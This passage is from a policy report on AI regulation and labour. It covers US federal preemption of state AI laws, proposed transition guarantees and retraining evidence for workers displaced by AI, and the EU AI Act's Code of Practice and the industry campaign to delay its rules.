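Companies would lose most of what they wanted from preemption if the federal standard were only a floor. A state could then require an auditor's approval before a developer released a model, which the July bill would not allow. If California did so, the rule would affect the whole country, because developers rarely build a separate model for one state. Companies would get relief from weaker state laws, but complying with those takes little extra work once they have met the federal standard.

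A floor also requires someone to decide which laws are more protective. Fiefia's HB 286 would have required developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. The FRONTIER Act's deadline is 72 hours, so the state deadline would give way. But a company that earned $600 million a year and had spent $900 million on AI development over three years would have to publish a safety plan in Utah but not under the July bill, which has a $1 billion spending threshold. Utah's law would be more protective for that company but less protective for a larger one. A court could reach different answers depending on whether it compared the laws as a whole, clause by clause or company by company.

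Several parties have accepted a federal floor in principle. The forty organisations requested one in the spring, though neither the AFL-CIO nor the AFT appears to have endorsed Trahan's revision. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts. Amodei also accepted a floor in his November outline, although Anthropic's October draft bill did not include one.

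Industry groups have not accepted a federal floor. Schruers said that preemption "for its own sake" was not the objective and that the question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach". A floor would not provide one unless states stopped adding to it. If Yandle was right about such alliances, supporters who cared mainly about preemption will now drop out. BSA and the Information Technology Industry Council may be among them.

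Obernolte had not agreed to the change, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Politico reporting summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, so a bill that needs 60 votes will need at least four Republicans. It will also need Trump's signature, and his staff called Utah's milder bill "unfixable". Companies can therefore still block a floor, but doing so leaves them under the state laws, with no federal limit on new ones. Democrats won full control of six more states in November, which makes further state laws more likely and gives companies more reason to compromise.

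## Retraining and transition guarantees

The June draft of the Great American AI Act offered workers very little in exchange for a limit on state laws, and unions and their allies in Congress want more. A transition guarantee is an enforceable promise of help, such as notice, retraining, income support or another job, to workers affected by automation. Few of the proposals in Congress qualify, because most would fund programmes without entitling any particular worker to help.

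The case for a guarantee still rests mainly on forecasts. AI has not yet caused major displacement, and most of the layoffs linked to it have been in the technology industry, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. But Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. In an October 2026 poll, nearly 80 per cent of Americans called it extremely or very important to protect workers in the age of AI.

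### What unions and legislators ask for

| Demand | Who pays | What triggers it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice and reporting of AI layoffs | Employers | A planned layoff, or a reporting deadline | Workers who sue over missing notice; the Labor Department for reports |
| Bargaining before new technology | Employers and unions, in time and concessions | A plan to introduce a system | The National Labor Relations Board, or an arbitrator under a contract |
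| Retraining | Mostly taxpayers, sometimes employers | Job loss, or the risk of it | The agency that funds the course |
| Extended unemployment pay | Employers through payroll taxes, and the federal government | High unemployment, or an individual's displacement | State unemployment agencies |
| Redeployment rights | Employers | The abolition of a job | An arbitrator under a contract |
| Levies on AI companies | Developers or data centre operators | Revenue, tokens or electricity use | The Internal Revenue Service |

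US law usually requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff, and workers can sue for back pay if their employer doesn't. Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish quarterly figures on layoffs, hiring and retraining, but it would not give workers earlier notice of layoffs.

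The figures would also depend on employers' explanations for their cuts. *Breaking AI's Black Box*, an article in the conservative magazine Commonplace, describes Wall Street cheering as companies tell investors that AI will let them shrink their workforces. Those companies have a reason to overstate AI's role in layoffs, but they would have a reason to understate it if Congress later taxed AI layoffs. The Warner and Hawley data would therefore be most reliable while companies had nothing to gain or lose from them.

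Bargaining could give workers influence before a decision is final. New Jersey's FAIR Act, which cleared a state Senate committee 5–0 on 1 October 2026, would require employers to give workers and any union 60 days' written notice before introducing software to monitor or evaluate staff. If the union raised concerns within 30 days, the employer would have to reply in writing before using the tool, according to the National Law Review's *New Regulation on Employer Use of AI-Based Systems in Workplace* (2026). But the employer could reject those concerns. The bill covers tools used on workers, so it would probably not apply to a chatbot that replaced them.

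Commonplace proposes a similar right to notice and consultation at companies with 500 or more employees, which employ more than half of American workers. A duty to bargain with unions covers far fewer people, because only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* (2026) recommends letting states organise bargaining over AI across several employers at once, which federal labour law now prevents. Lifting that restriction would benefit unions that also oppose a new federal limit on state AI laws.

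California's unions backed nine AI bills in 2026. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the state's labour federation, said one aim was to ensure that "no non-humans should be able to fire you or discipline you", according to CBS News' *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections*. Governor Newsom had signed none of them when union leaders rallied in San Francisco just before Labor Day, and he had until 30 September to decide. In October 2025 he had vetoed SB 7, a similar bill on human review of dismissals. Such a rule protects workers from unfair automated decisions, but a human manager could still replace them with a machine.

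### The bills in Congress

| Proposal | What it would provide | Trigger | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner and Hawley, November 2025 | Public data | Layoffs related to AI | Employers' reporting costs |
| Warner's National Workforce Transition Fund Act, July 2026 | Training, support services, grants to employers that keep or redeploy staff | Job loss or disruption, judged from labour-market data | An end to fast tax write-offs for AI data centres |
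| Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act, August 2026 | Grants to create jobs | Tax rate rises with unemployment | Tax on AI companies' tokens or revenue |
| Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, September 2026 | A fund that could pay for retraining, among other things | None reported | Taxes on digital advertising, AI use and excess profits |
| Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, October 2026 | Longer and higher unemployment benefits, pay while retraining | High unemployment, or displacement by technology | Wyden proposes a tax on data centres |

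Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, has made the proposal closest to a guarantee, because it expands unemployment insurance, which gives eligible workers a legal right to payment. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), his bill would set minimum federal standards for benefits, cover more types of worker, and create a jobseeker's allowance for people outside the system, such as gig workers. Benefits would last 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5 per cent, twice the usual maximum of 26.

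That trigger depends on the national unemployment rate, and AI could eliminate an entire occupation without setting off the extension. The American labour force has about 170 million people, so 100,000 extra unemployed would raise the rate by 0.06 of a percentage point. The rate would rise from 4.5 to 8.5 per cent only if another 6.8 million people became unemployed.

Wyden's bill deals with this partly through a separate programme, Transition Wages, for workers displaced by technological change. Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that they could receive up to 26 additional weeks of support while retraining, and that income support could last up to two years. The programme does not depend on a rise in unemployment, but somebody would have to decide whether technology caused each job loss. That may be hard to establish when a company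 adopts AI, loses a customer and closes an office in the same year.

Unemployment among recent college graduates averaged 5.5 per cent over a year, according to New York Federal Reserve data cited in a Common Dreams opinion piece. If AI leads companies to hire fewer beginners, young people who cannot find a first job normally cannot claim unemployment insurance, because they have not lost a job. Wyden's jobseeker's allowance could help them, depending on its eligibility rules.

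Under Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), workers would not have to show that AI was the sole or primary reason they lost their jobs. The Labor Secretary would instead use evidence such as unemployment claims and hiring trends to decide which groups get priority. Unions and other worker organisations would hold a third of the appointed seats on an advisory board.

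The bill would create something close to a redeployment right, but only at employers that choose to apply for a grant. An applicant would sign a compact with the Labor Secretary that set targets for keeping or redeploying staff and pay standards for redeployed workers, and required the employer to consult staff. The government could recover the money from an employer that broke the terms.

Two other clauses weaken the help for workers. Under one training programme, participants would pay a third of the cost on enrolment and another third if they failed to finish. Somebody who dropped out of a $6,000 course to take a job would pay $4,000 in total. Congress would also have to release the fund's money through its ordinary spending bills, so a later Congress could leave it unspent.

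Representative Greg Casar wants to create jobs directly. When unemployment is 5 per cent or less, his bill would tax either the value of tokens, the small units of data that AI models process, at 2 per cent or revenue from AI services at 3 per cent, whichever raised more. The rates would rise with unemployment, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. A new Work Protection Administration would award grants for work in fields such as childcare, housing and infrastructure. The jobs would offer at least 30 hours a week, health coverage and 12 weeks of paid leave, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. Organisations would compete for the grants, so a displaced worker would have no right to one of the jobs.

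Senator Mark Kelly's bill has the broadest taxes: 5 per cent on digital advertising revenue, a tax on AI usage, and 50 per cent on excess profits. The advertising tax would fall mostly on companies such as Google and Meta, whatever effect their AI models had on jobs. When Kelly first proposed a fund in 2025, a lobbyist asked how anyone could quantify a tax on social harm, and called it "not a fully baked idea", according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025). Taxing revenue or profits avoids the need to measure harm, but it means that what a company owes doesn't depend on the harm it causes.

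Economists who want to tax AI's gains often prefer broader taxes. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings said a tax on AI would slow adoption without raising enough to deal with the national debt, and suggested changing how the country taxes capital. The Tax Foundation thought ending write-offs for data centres might drive investment overseas. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* summarises these arguments and several others.

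### A special programme or a stronger safety net

The union side does not agree that workers displaced by AI need a separate programme. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, published in October as the first of its briefs with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, recommends higher and longer unemployment benefits, more uniform eligibility, and incentives for employers that make benefits easier to claim. It cautions against a stand-alone AI programme because officials would struggle to define eligibility and Congress might fail to renew it.

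Both problems affected Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which Congress created in 1962 for workers who lost jobs to imports. Groups of workers had to petition the Labor Department and show that trade had contributed to their layoffs. The programme failed to reach many of the people it was meant for, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). Its authorisation lapsed in July 2022, and the department stopped certifying new groups. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* concludes, "We don’t need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders."

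With a general safety net, nobody has to predict which jobs AI will eliminate. But Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that unemployment insurance was designed to replace some of a worker's pay during a short search for similar work, not to provide retraining. A translator whose occupation is shrinking may need a year or more to learn another one. Wyden's bill would improve benefits for everyone and add extra weeks of benefits for people who retrain.

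*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that unions run a new system of unemployment benefits and retraining. This would put unions in contact with workers who have never had one in their workplace, so the plan would probably get few Republican votes.

### Does retraining work?

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) has the most relevant record because it served people who lost jobs through economic change. It paid for training and extended income support. Two careful studies of the program reached opposite conclusions.

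The research firm Mathematica evaluated the programme for the Labor Department (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*, 2012). It matched participants with similar workers who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefits and followed both groups for four years. Participants earned less while they trained, and still earned about $3,300 less in the fourth year. A companion cost-benefit analysis estimated a net loss to society of about $54,000 per participant.

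Matching cannot remove every difference between the groups. Workers who expected to find a new job quickly had little reason to join TAA, so participants may have had worse prospects from the start. Many of them also finished their courses during the recession that began in late 2007.

Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) avoids the first problem by comparing the later earnings of workers whose petitions went to lenient and strict investigators. The Labor Department assigned each petition to an investigator, and some investigators approved more petitions than others. Workers did not choose their investigator, so whether they got a lenient one was close to random. The study used records on about 300,000 displaced workers.

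Workers who won approval gave up about $10,000 in income while they trained, but over ten years they earned about $50,000 more in total than they otherwise would have. The yearly gain shrank to roughly zero by the end of the decade.

Hyman's design is stronger, and his longer follow-up explains part of the disagreement, because four years of data capture most of the cost of training but only some of the benefit. However, his result applies to borderline cases, where the choice of investigator mattered. He also measured the whole package, so his result does not separate the effect of the courses from that of the income support.

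Randomised trials give the best evidence on particular kinds of training. Sector-based programmes prepare people for specific jobs in an industry with vacancies, such as health care or IT support, and usually help with childcare, transport or finding work. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), Katz, Roth and colleagues reviewed trials of several such programmes and found that they raised earnings by about a tenth to a third, mostly by moving people into better-paid industries. In a trial that randomly assigned 2,544 low-income applicants aged 18 to 24, the Year Up programme raised quarterly earnings by about 53 per cent a year and a half after enrolment (Fein and Hamadyk, *Bridging the Opportunity Divide for Low-Income Youth*, 2018).

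These programmes screened their applicants and mostly served people on low pay, so the results may not carry over to a 50-year-old accountant. Someone who lost a $90,000 salary could complete an excellent course and still earn less than before. Ordinary public training has done worse in trials. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson, Rotz and colleagues, 2017) reported an experiment in 28 local areas, which found that access to federally funded training did not raise earnings over 30 months. Some people in the comparison group found training elsewhere, which would have hidden part of any benefit.

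*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 1.6 million spells of federal job training between 2012 and 2023, comparing trainees with similar workers who received only help with job searches. Training still benefited people leaving occupations exposed to AI, although their gains were about 25 per cent smaller than those of other trainees. Those who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29 per cent less than those who chose more general training. The study is not an experiment, and most of its data predate ChatGPT, but its findings do not support the idea that all displaced workers should learn to work with AI.

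Wage insurance may suit older workers better than a retraining course. It pays part of the difference when somebody takes a new job at lower pay. TAA offered it to workers aged 50 and over, so *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared workers just above and below that age. Eligible workers found jobs sooner and earned more over the following years, and the researchers concluded that the programme paid for itself. Warner's bill would allow pilot projects on wage insurance, but none of the main bills would offer it nationally.

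### The longshore agreement of 1960

A union can also negotiate a guarantee without legislation. In October 1960 the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement with West Coast port employers. Employers could bring in machines, use smaller crews and drop rules that required workers to handle cargo more often than necessary. In exchange they paid about $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund. With earlier contributions, the fund came to $29 million, or more than $300 million in today's money.

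Workers could enforce the fund's guarantees. Employers could not use mechanisation as a reason to lay off fully registered longshoremen, known as A men. If the machines reduced the available work, the fund would top up A men's pay to 35 hours' worth a week. Somebody who retired at 65 with 25 years' service would receive $7,920, and men could retire earlier. The agreement relied on retirement to shrink the workforce and hardly used retraining.

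Cargo grew so much in the 1960s that the pay guarantee was barely needed, and in 1966 the parties shared out the money set aside for it. Paul Hartman's 1969 study, *Collective Bargaining and Productivity*, found that employers saved much more than they had paid. So the agreement was a success, but the guarantee was never tested by the loss of work it was meant to cover. It also excluded the workers most likely to lose work, who were casual workers and the B men, who had less seniority. Disputes over container work and guaranteed pay contributed to a strike of more than four months in 1971 and 1972.

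The dockworkers' bargain depended on conditions that most workers threatened by AI don't have. The dockworkers could close ports, their employers all negotiated together, and the workforce was old enough to shrink through retirement. Screenwriters and nurses come closer, since studios and hospitals cannot easily replace all of them at once.

The agreement does show who has to take part in negotiations. The shipping companies paid because they owned the machines and kept the savings, while the makers of the cranes paid nothing. A union that negotiates with a bank over AI is in the same position, because the frontier developer that sold the bank its model takes no part. This is the main practical argument for a levy, which can be charged to developers that no union bargains with.

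### What companies offer instead

AI companies have mostly offered training. In 2025, Microsoft announced its Elevate programme, which will give schools, colleges and non-profits $4 billion in cash and technology over five years and aims to help 20 million people earn AI credentials. OpenAI said the same year that it would certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030. The AFT's academy for teachers and Microsoft's courses for construction workers are also part of this training effort. Anthropic's Economic Futures Program funds research on how AI affects work.

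Even if Microsoft spent all of its $4 billion on credentials, that would be $200 per person. The sector programmes that raised earnings in trials cost thousands of dollars per participant. A short certificate could still help someone who has a job and needs to learn a new tool, which is what most of these courses are for, but it is a poor substitute for income or a new occupation.

Employers similarly argue for leaving training to them. The lobbyist who criticised Kelly's fund told Roll Call that the private sector was "investing heavily in worker retraining", so government mandates might be unnecessary. Mark Muro of Brookings replied that firms find it hard to justify spending on skills, and that community colleges and regional programmes would matter more. A company that trains its staff may lose them to a competitor, and it has even less reason to train people it is about to dismiss.

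Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, propose a tax credit covering 30 per cent of a company's spending on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee each year. A company would have to spend about $8,300 on an employee in a year to receive the maximum. Taxpayers would fund the credit, which would benefit people who still have jobs.

Some executives have supported measures beyond retraining. Osmonbekov reports that Amodei suggested a 3 per cent tax on revenue from model usage, with the government redistributing the proceeds, and called it a "reasonable solution to the problem" although it was against his economic interest. OpenAI's Sam Altman met Senator Bernie Sanders in June and agreed that the public should have a stake in AI companies. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered Osmonbekov's questions about whether they supported the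 tax and ownership bills.

Unions rarely oppose retraining. AFSCME's August resolution, for example, calls for taxes on the AI industry to pay for it. Unions object when companies offer nothing else, because a course does not cover the rent or guarantee a job, and it leaves the decision to automate with the employer. The Economic Policy Institute's November brief therefore emphasizes collective bargaining, through which unions have already won limits on displacement. Hertel-Fernandez quotes a similar complaint from about 75 years ago, in which the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a union federation, imagined a worker replaced by a machine asking, "But what am I supposed to use for money?"

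The evidence backs the unions on income support and partly on training. Hyman's study suggests that training combined with income support can work, while the weak results from ordinary public courses suggest that training alone often does not.

### A budget for 100,000 workers

The budget below assumes that 100,000 people lose their jobs to AI in one year, that all of them retrain, and that the benefit is $480 a week, close to the recent national average. It covers only what they would receive beyond the first 26 weeks of ordinary unemployment benefits, which employers' payroll taxes already fund.

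The short version adds the 26 weeks of Transition Wages in Wyden's bill and a sector-based course. The four programmes in WorkAdvance, one of the randomised trials, cost between $5,200 and $6,700 per person in the early 2010s, or roughly $8,000 at today's prices. In the long version, income support lasts two years in total, including 78 weeks after ordinary benefits end. The course is as intensive as Year Up, which cost about $28,000 per person. Some of that paid for stipends, which are already counted under income support, so $30,000 is a reasonable figure after inflation.

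| | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra income support | 26 weeks: $12,480 | 78 weeks: $37,440 |
| Training | $8,000 | $30,000 |
| Cost per worker | $20,480 | $67,440 |
| Cost for 100,000 workers | $2.05 billion | $6.74 billion |

Several existing proposals could raise sums of this size:

- Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, expects $1.76 billion a year from a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres' electricity, according to Leddy. Her bill would spend it on other things, such as housing and public lands. Covering the short version would take a rate of about 1.2 cents, and the long version about 3.8 cents.
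- A 3 per cent tax on AI revenue, the starting rate in Casar's bill, would cover the short version if the taxed companies earned about $68 billion a year between them. The long version would need $225 billion.
- Denying AI data centres bonus depreciation, which lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment at once, would raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). An average of $3 billion a year would pay for about 146,000 workers on the short version or 44,000 on the long one.

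The money from slower depreciation is less dependable than it looks. Companies would still deduct the cost of their equipment, but over a longer period, so the Treasury would collect more tax at first and less later. Warner's five-year fund would receive the early gains, and the general budget would bear the later losses. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Sen. Warner's office, describes another of his bills, which would let data centres keep the write-off if they met high environmental standards. If Congress passed that version instead, and most new data centres qualified, there would be little money for workers.

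The cost is manageable at this scale, but the scale could be wrong by a large factor. Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO has cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could displace about 7 per cent of American workers within ten years, or about 1.2 million people a year. At that rate, the short version would cost about $25 billion a year and the long one $81 billion. Paying for the short version with an electricity tax would require a rate of around 14 cents per kilowatt-hour, probably more than most data centres pay for the electricity itself.

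The true cost would be lower because not everyone would retrain and some would find work within weeks, though administration and support such as childcare would add to it. Casar's levy rates rise with unemployment, when more workers need help, whereas Wyden has not yet set the rate of his tax on data centres' receipts, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026).

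### One law or two

No frontier safety law in the United States contains a transition guarantee, and neither does the FRONTIER Act. The closest provision in the June draft was a statement about AI in mass-layoff notices, from which workers would have learned why they were losing their jobs but received nothing else. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's data centre moratorium would last until Congress had acted to prevent AI from displacing workers and other conditions were met, but it does not specify what workers should receive.

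Warner's framework puts mandatory testing of frontier models, under the National Security Agency, in one bill and the workforce fund in another.

Combining transition guarantees with safety laws would give unions a reason to spend money and effort on frontier safety. Even a federation as divided as the AFL-CIO could easily agree on a fund for anyone who loses a job. Companies that accept audits in return for preemption might also accept a levy, and Amodei's 3 per cent would be a natural opening offer. Unions will lose most of their power to demand anything in return once Congress passes a safety law with preemption.

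The arguments against combining the two in one bill are mostly about who would have to agree. A law with duties on every employer that automates jobs would also involve retailers, banks and the rest of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's membership, unlike a frontier law. Different committees would have to approve each half, since the FRONTIER Act is before House Energy and Commerce, while taxes and unemployment insurance belong to Ways and Means and the Senate Finance Committee. Obernolte and Trahan tried one large package and ended up splitting it into 11 bills.

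Senate procedure also favours keeping a worker fund separate from safety law. Taxes and benefits can go in a budget bill, which can pass with a simple majority. Safety audits generally cannot, because they barely affect federal revenue or spending. With Wyden chairing the Finance Committee from January, the new Democratic majority could pass a worker fund through the Senate without a Republican vote, but not one attached to the FRONTIER Act. Either bill would still need President Trump's signature.

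It is probably better to negotiate the two together but write them as separate laws. A levy limited to frontier developers would put no new duties on other employers, and the existing unemployment system could pay out the money. This would avoid most of the Chamber's likely objections, although it would do nothing for workers who want a say before their employer introduces the technology. One law could pass without the other, so unions could withhold support for preemption until the worker fund becomes law.

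## Positions in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union already has a binding law on frontier developers, so companies there argue mostly about its details and timing. The United Kingdom has no such law, and its government wants an international agreement first. The main union federation in each place has asked for rules on how employers use AI and has made few demands of the companies that train it.

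### What the AI Act requires of developers

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Most of it regulates uses of AI by risk, but one chapter places duties on providers of general-purpose models. Every provider must document its model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

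The act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. The act has no revenue test. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The risks include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as in the American laws, but also harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

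The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrections and fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while New York's RAISE Act caps fines for repeat violations at $3 million. The Commission can also take a model off the market. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*.

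Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

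In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents, including how many had happened and where they had affected the EU. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which reports this request, also describes an open letter from three advocacy groups. They wanted the EU to verify what companies tell it because the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. American bills address the same weakness mainly through outside audits.

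### How the Code of Practice came about

The act sets out general duties, and a Code of Practice translates them into specific steps. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code between September 2024 and July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign and follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with the act, while those that don't sign have the same legal duties and must prove compliance some other way.

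More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed to the Code. The Commission's announcement, reproduced in Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, lists model providers, small firms, academics, safety experts, copyright holders and civil society organisations, but not unions. Some unions may have taken part as civil society, but the Commission evidently did not see them as a separate group with an interest in the result, as it would have for a law on working hours.

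Participants also complained about unequal influence. In March 2025, politicians who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for it, that the draft Code made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy "entirely voluntary". They said that the legislators had never intended this (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, 2025). The Commission now lists threats to fundamental rights among the risks that the largest providers must address, so the negotiators seem to have won at least part of the argument.

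EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), from a coalition of digital rights groups and others, said that civil society had long criticised industry's heavy influence on the Code. It also mentioned a complaint to the EU's ombudsman about a conflict of interest at the AI Office. The letter does not identify clauses that companies changed, so it is better evidence that civil society distrusted the process than that industry captured it.

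Companies have kept a direct role since the Code appeared, through a taskforce in which signatories and the AI Office work out how to apply it. At the taskforce's fourth meeting, in July 2026, the office said that developers may rely on marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict proof, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. Such clauses let a developer accept a danger because other models already pose it. Companies don't always get the interpretation they want, but they hear it early and can argue.

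Civil society's equivalent is the Advisory Forum, which the act created to advise the Commission. EDRi complained in its July 2025 letter that the forum did not yet exist, and the forum did not hold its second meeting until November 2026. Its members then elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and another, from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, to represent non-commercial ones. The act names industry, start-ups, small firms, civil society and academia as members of the forum, but again does not mention unions.

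### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. A copy of the list from April had 28 names. By September, eight little-known firms were no longer listed and one had joined, but every large developer remained. No Chinese developer appears on either list.

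Anthropic said the Code advanced principles it had long supported and that the required safety frameworks built on its own published policy. It also asked for standards that could change with the technology. Google was less enthusiastic in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, where it raised concerns about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets.

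Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter. It said that other parts of the act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions over-reached, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. It must still comply with the act's transparency and copyright requirements and show that it does so by means other than the Code.

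Meta refused to sign any part of the EU's AI Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). Kroet added that companies that did not sign could expect more inspections.

Google and xAI both singled out copyright in their objections, and neither specifically objected to testing for weapons or loss of control. This suggests that developers find copyright rules more burdensome than safety testing. A company that already tests its models for dangerous capabilities can write up what it does, but it cannot easily change what it trained on. American frontier laws do not cover copyright, which may be one reason developers have found them easier to support.

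Signing the Code is weak evidence that a company wants binding rules. The duties apply whether or not it signs, so the main benefit of signing is a more predictable relationship with the regulator. Mistral's chief executive, for example, joined a public appeal to suspend the rules the month the Code was published, and the company then signed it.

### The campaign for a pause

On 3 July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, asked Commission president Ursula von der Leyen for a two-year "clock-stop" on parts of the AI Act. *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that they wanted to delay both the duties on general-purpose models, due a month later, and the rules on high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit decisions, due in August 2026. The companies said a delay would allow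 time for reasonable implementation and for simplifying the rules.

Trade associations in Brussels also wanted a delay. CCIA Europe, whose members include many of the largest American technology companies, had asked EU leaders in June to pause the act. DigitalEurope, which represents digital industries, and BusinessEurope, the confederation of national employers' bodies, sought more time for the high-risk rules. Most of their members use AI or build products with it, so those rules affect them far more than the duties on frontier models do.

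The Commission ruled out a pause that month, according to the law firm King & Spalding, and the model duties took effect on schedule. But in November it proposed a simplification package, the Digital Omnibus, that would delay the high-risk rules. Industry groups then tried to widen the delay. The German internet association eco argued that it had to cover general-purpose models too, because developers and users would otherwise face legal uncertainty.

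Meta asked for the most far-reaching changes. In March 2026 it sent Germany's digital ministry a two-page paper, *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, that proposed pausing the whole framework until at least August 2028. The rules on general-purpose models had already applied for seven months. Meta also wanted the AI Office to consider innovation when enforcing the act. Germany's lobby register (Lobbyregister, *Vereinfachung der Digitalgesetzgebung*, 2026) shows that Facebook Germany filed the paper and when the ministry received it. Meta's position is easier to document in Germany than in the United States, where lobbying reports do not show which side a company took.

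| Who asked | What they wanted | What the final law did |
|---|---|---|
| More than 40 European chief executives | Two-year pause on high-risk and general-purpose model rules | Delayed most high-risk rules by 16 months; left the model duties in force |
| Meta | Pause on the whole framework to at least August 2028 | The same; only the rules on AI inside regulated products wait until August 2028 |
| eco | The same delay for general-purpose models | No delay for them |
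| European DIGITAL SME Alliance | High-risk delay to at least August 2027, and until six months after standards and guidance were ready | A longer delay than the minimum, but on fixed dates |

The last row comes from the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Joint Letter*, in which small technology firms said they wanted to comply with the act but lacked the tools. The Federation of German Industries (BDI), a member of BusinessEurope, thought the package proposed too little. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* said the package did "not yet deliver genuine simplification" and asked for clear exemptions for research and pre-release testing.

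The European Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is now in force. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and workforce management, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

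The omnibus also gave the AI Office powers to inspect premises and order companies to preserve records. However, it weakened the act's AI literacy duty. Employers once had to "ensure" that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures that support this, according to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act*.

Frontier developers got no delay, but employers that use hiring and monitoring software got 16 more months to comply with the rules that matter most to unions.

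It is hard to tell how much lobbying contributed. The law's official explanation is that technical standards were late and governments had been slow to set up national authorities. In its letter, EDRi accepted that standards were late but blamed industry, whose representatives did most of the writing. *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights*, by the German campaign group LobbyControl, points to the digital industry's lobbying budget, which rose from €113 million to €151 million a year between 2023 and 2025. But the largest spenders did not win a delay for their own models, as they presumably would have if money had decided the matter.

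### What European unions ask for

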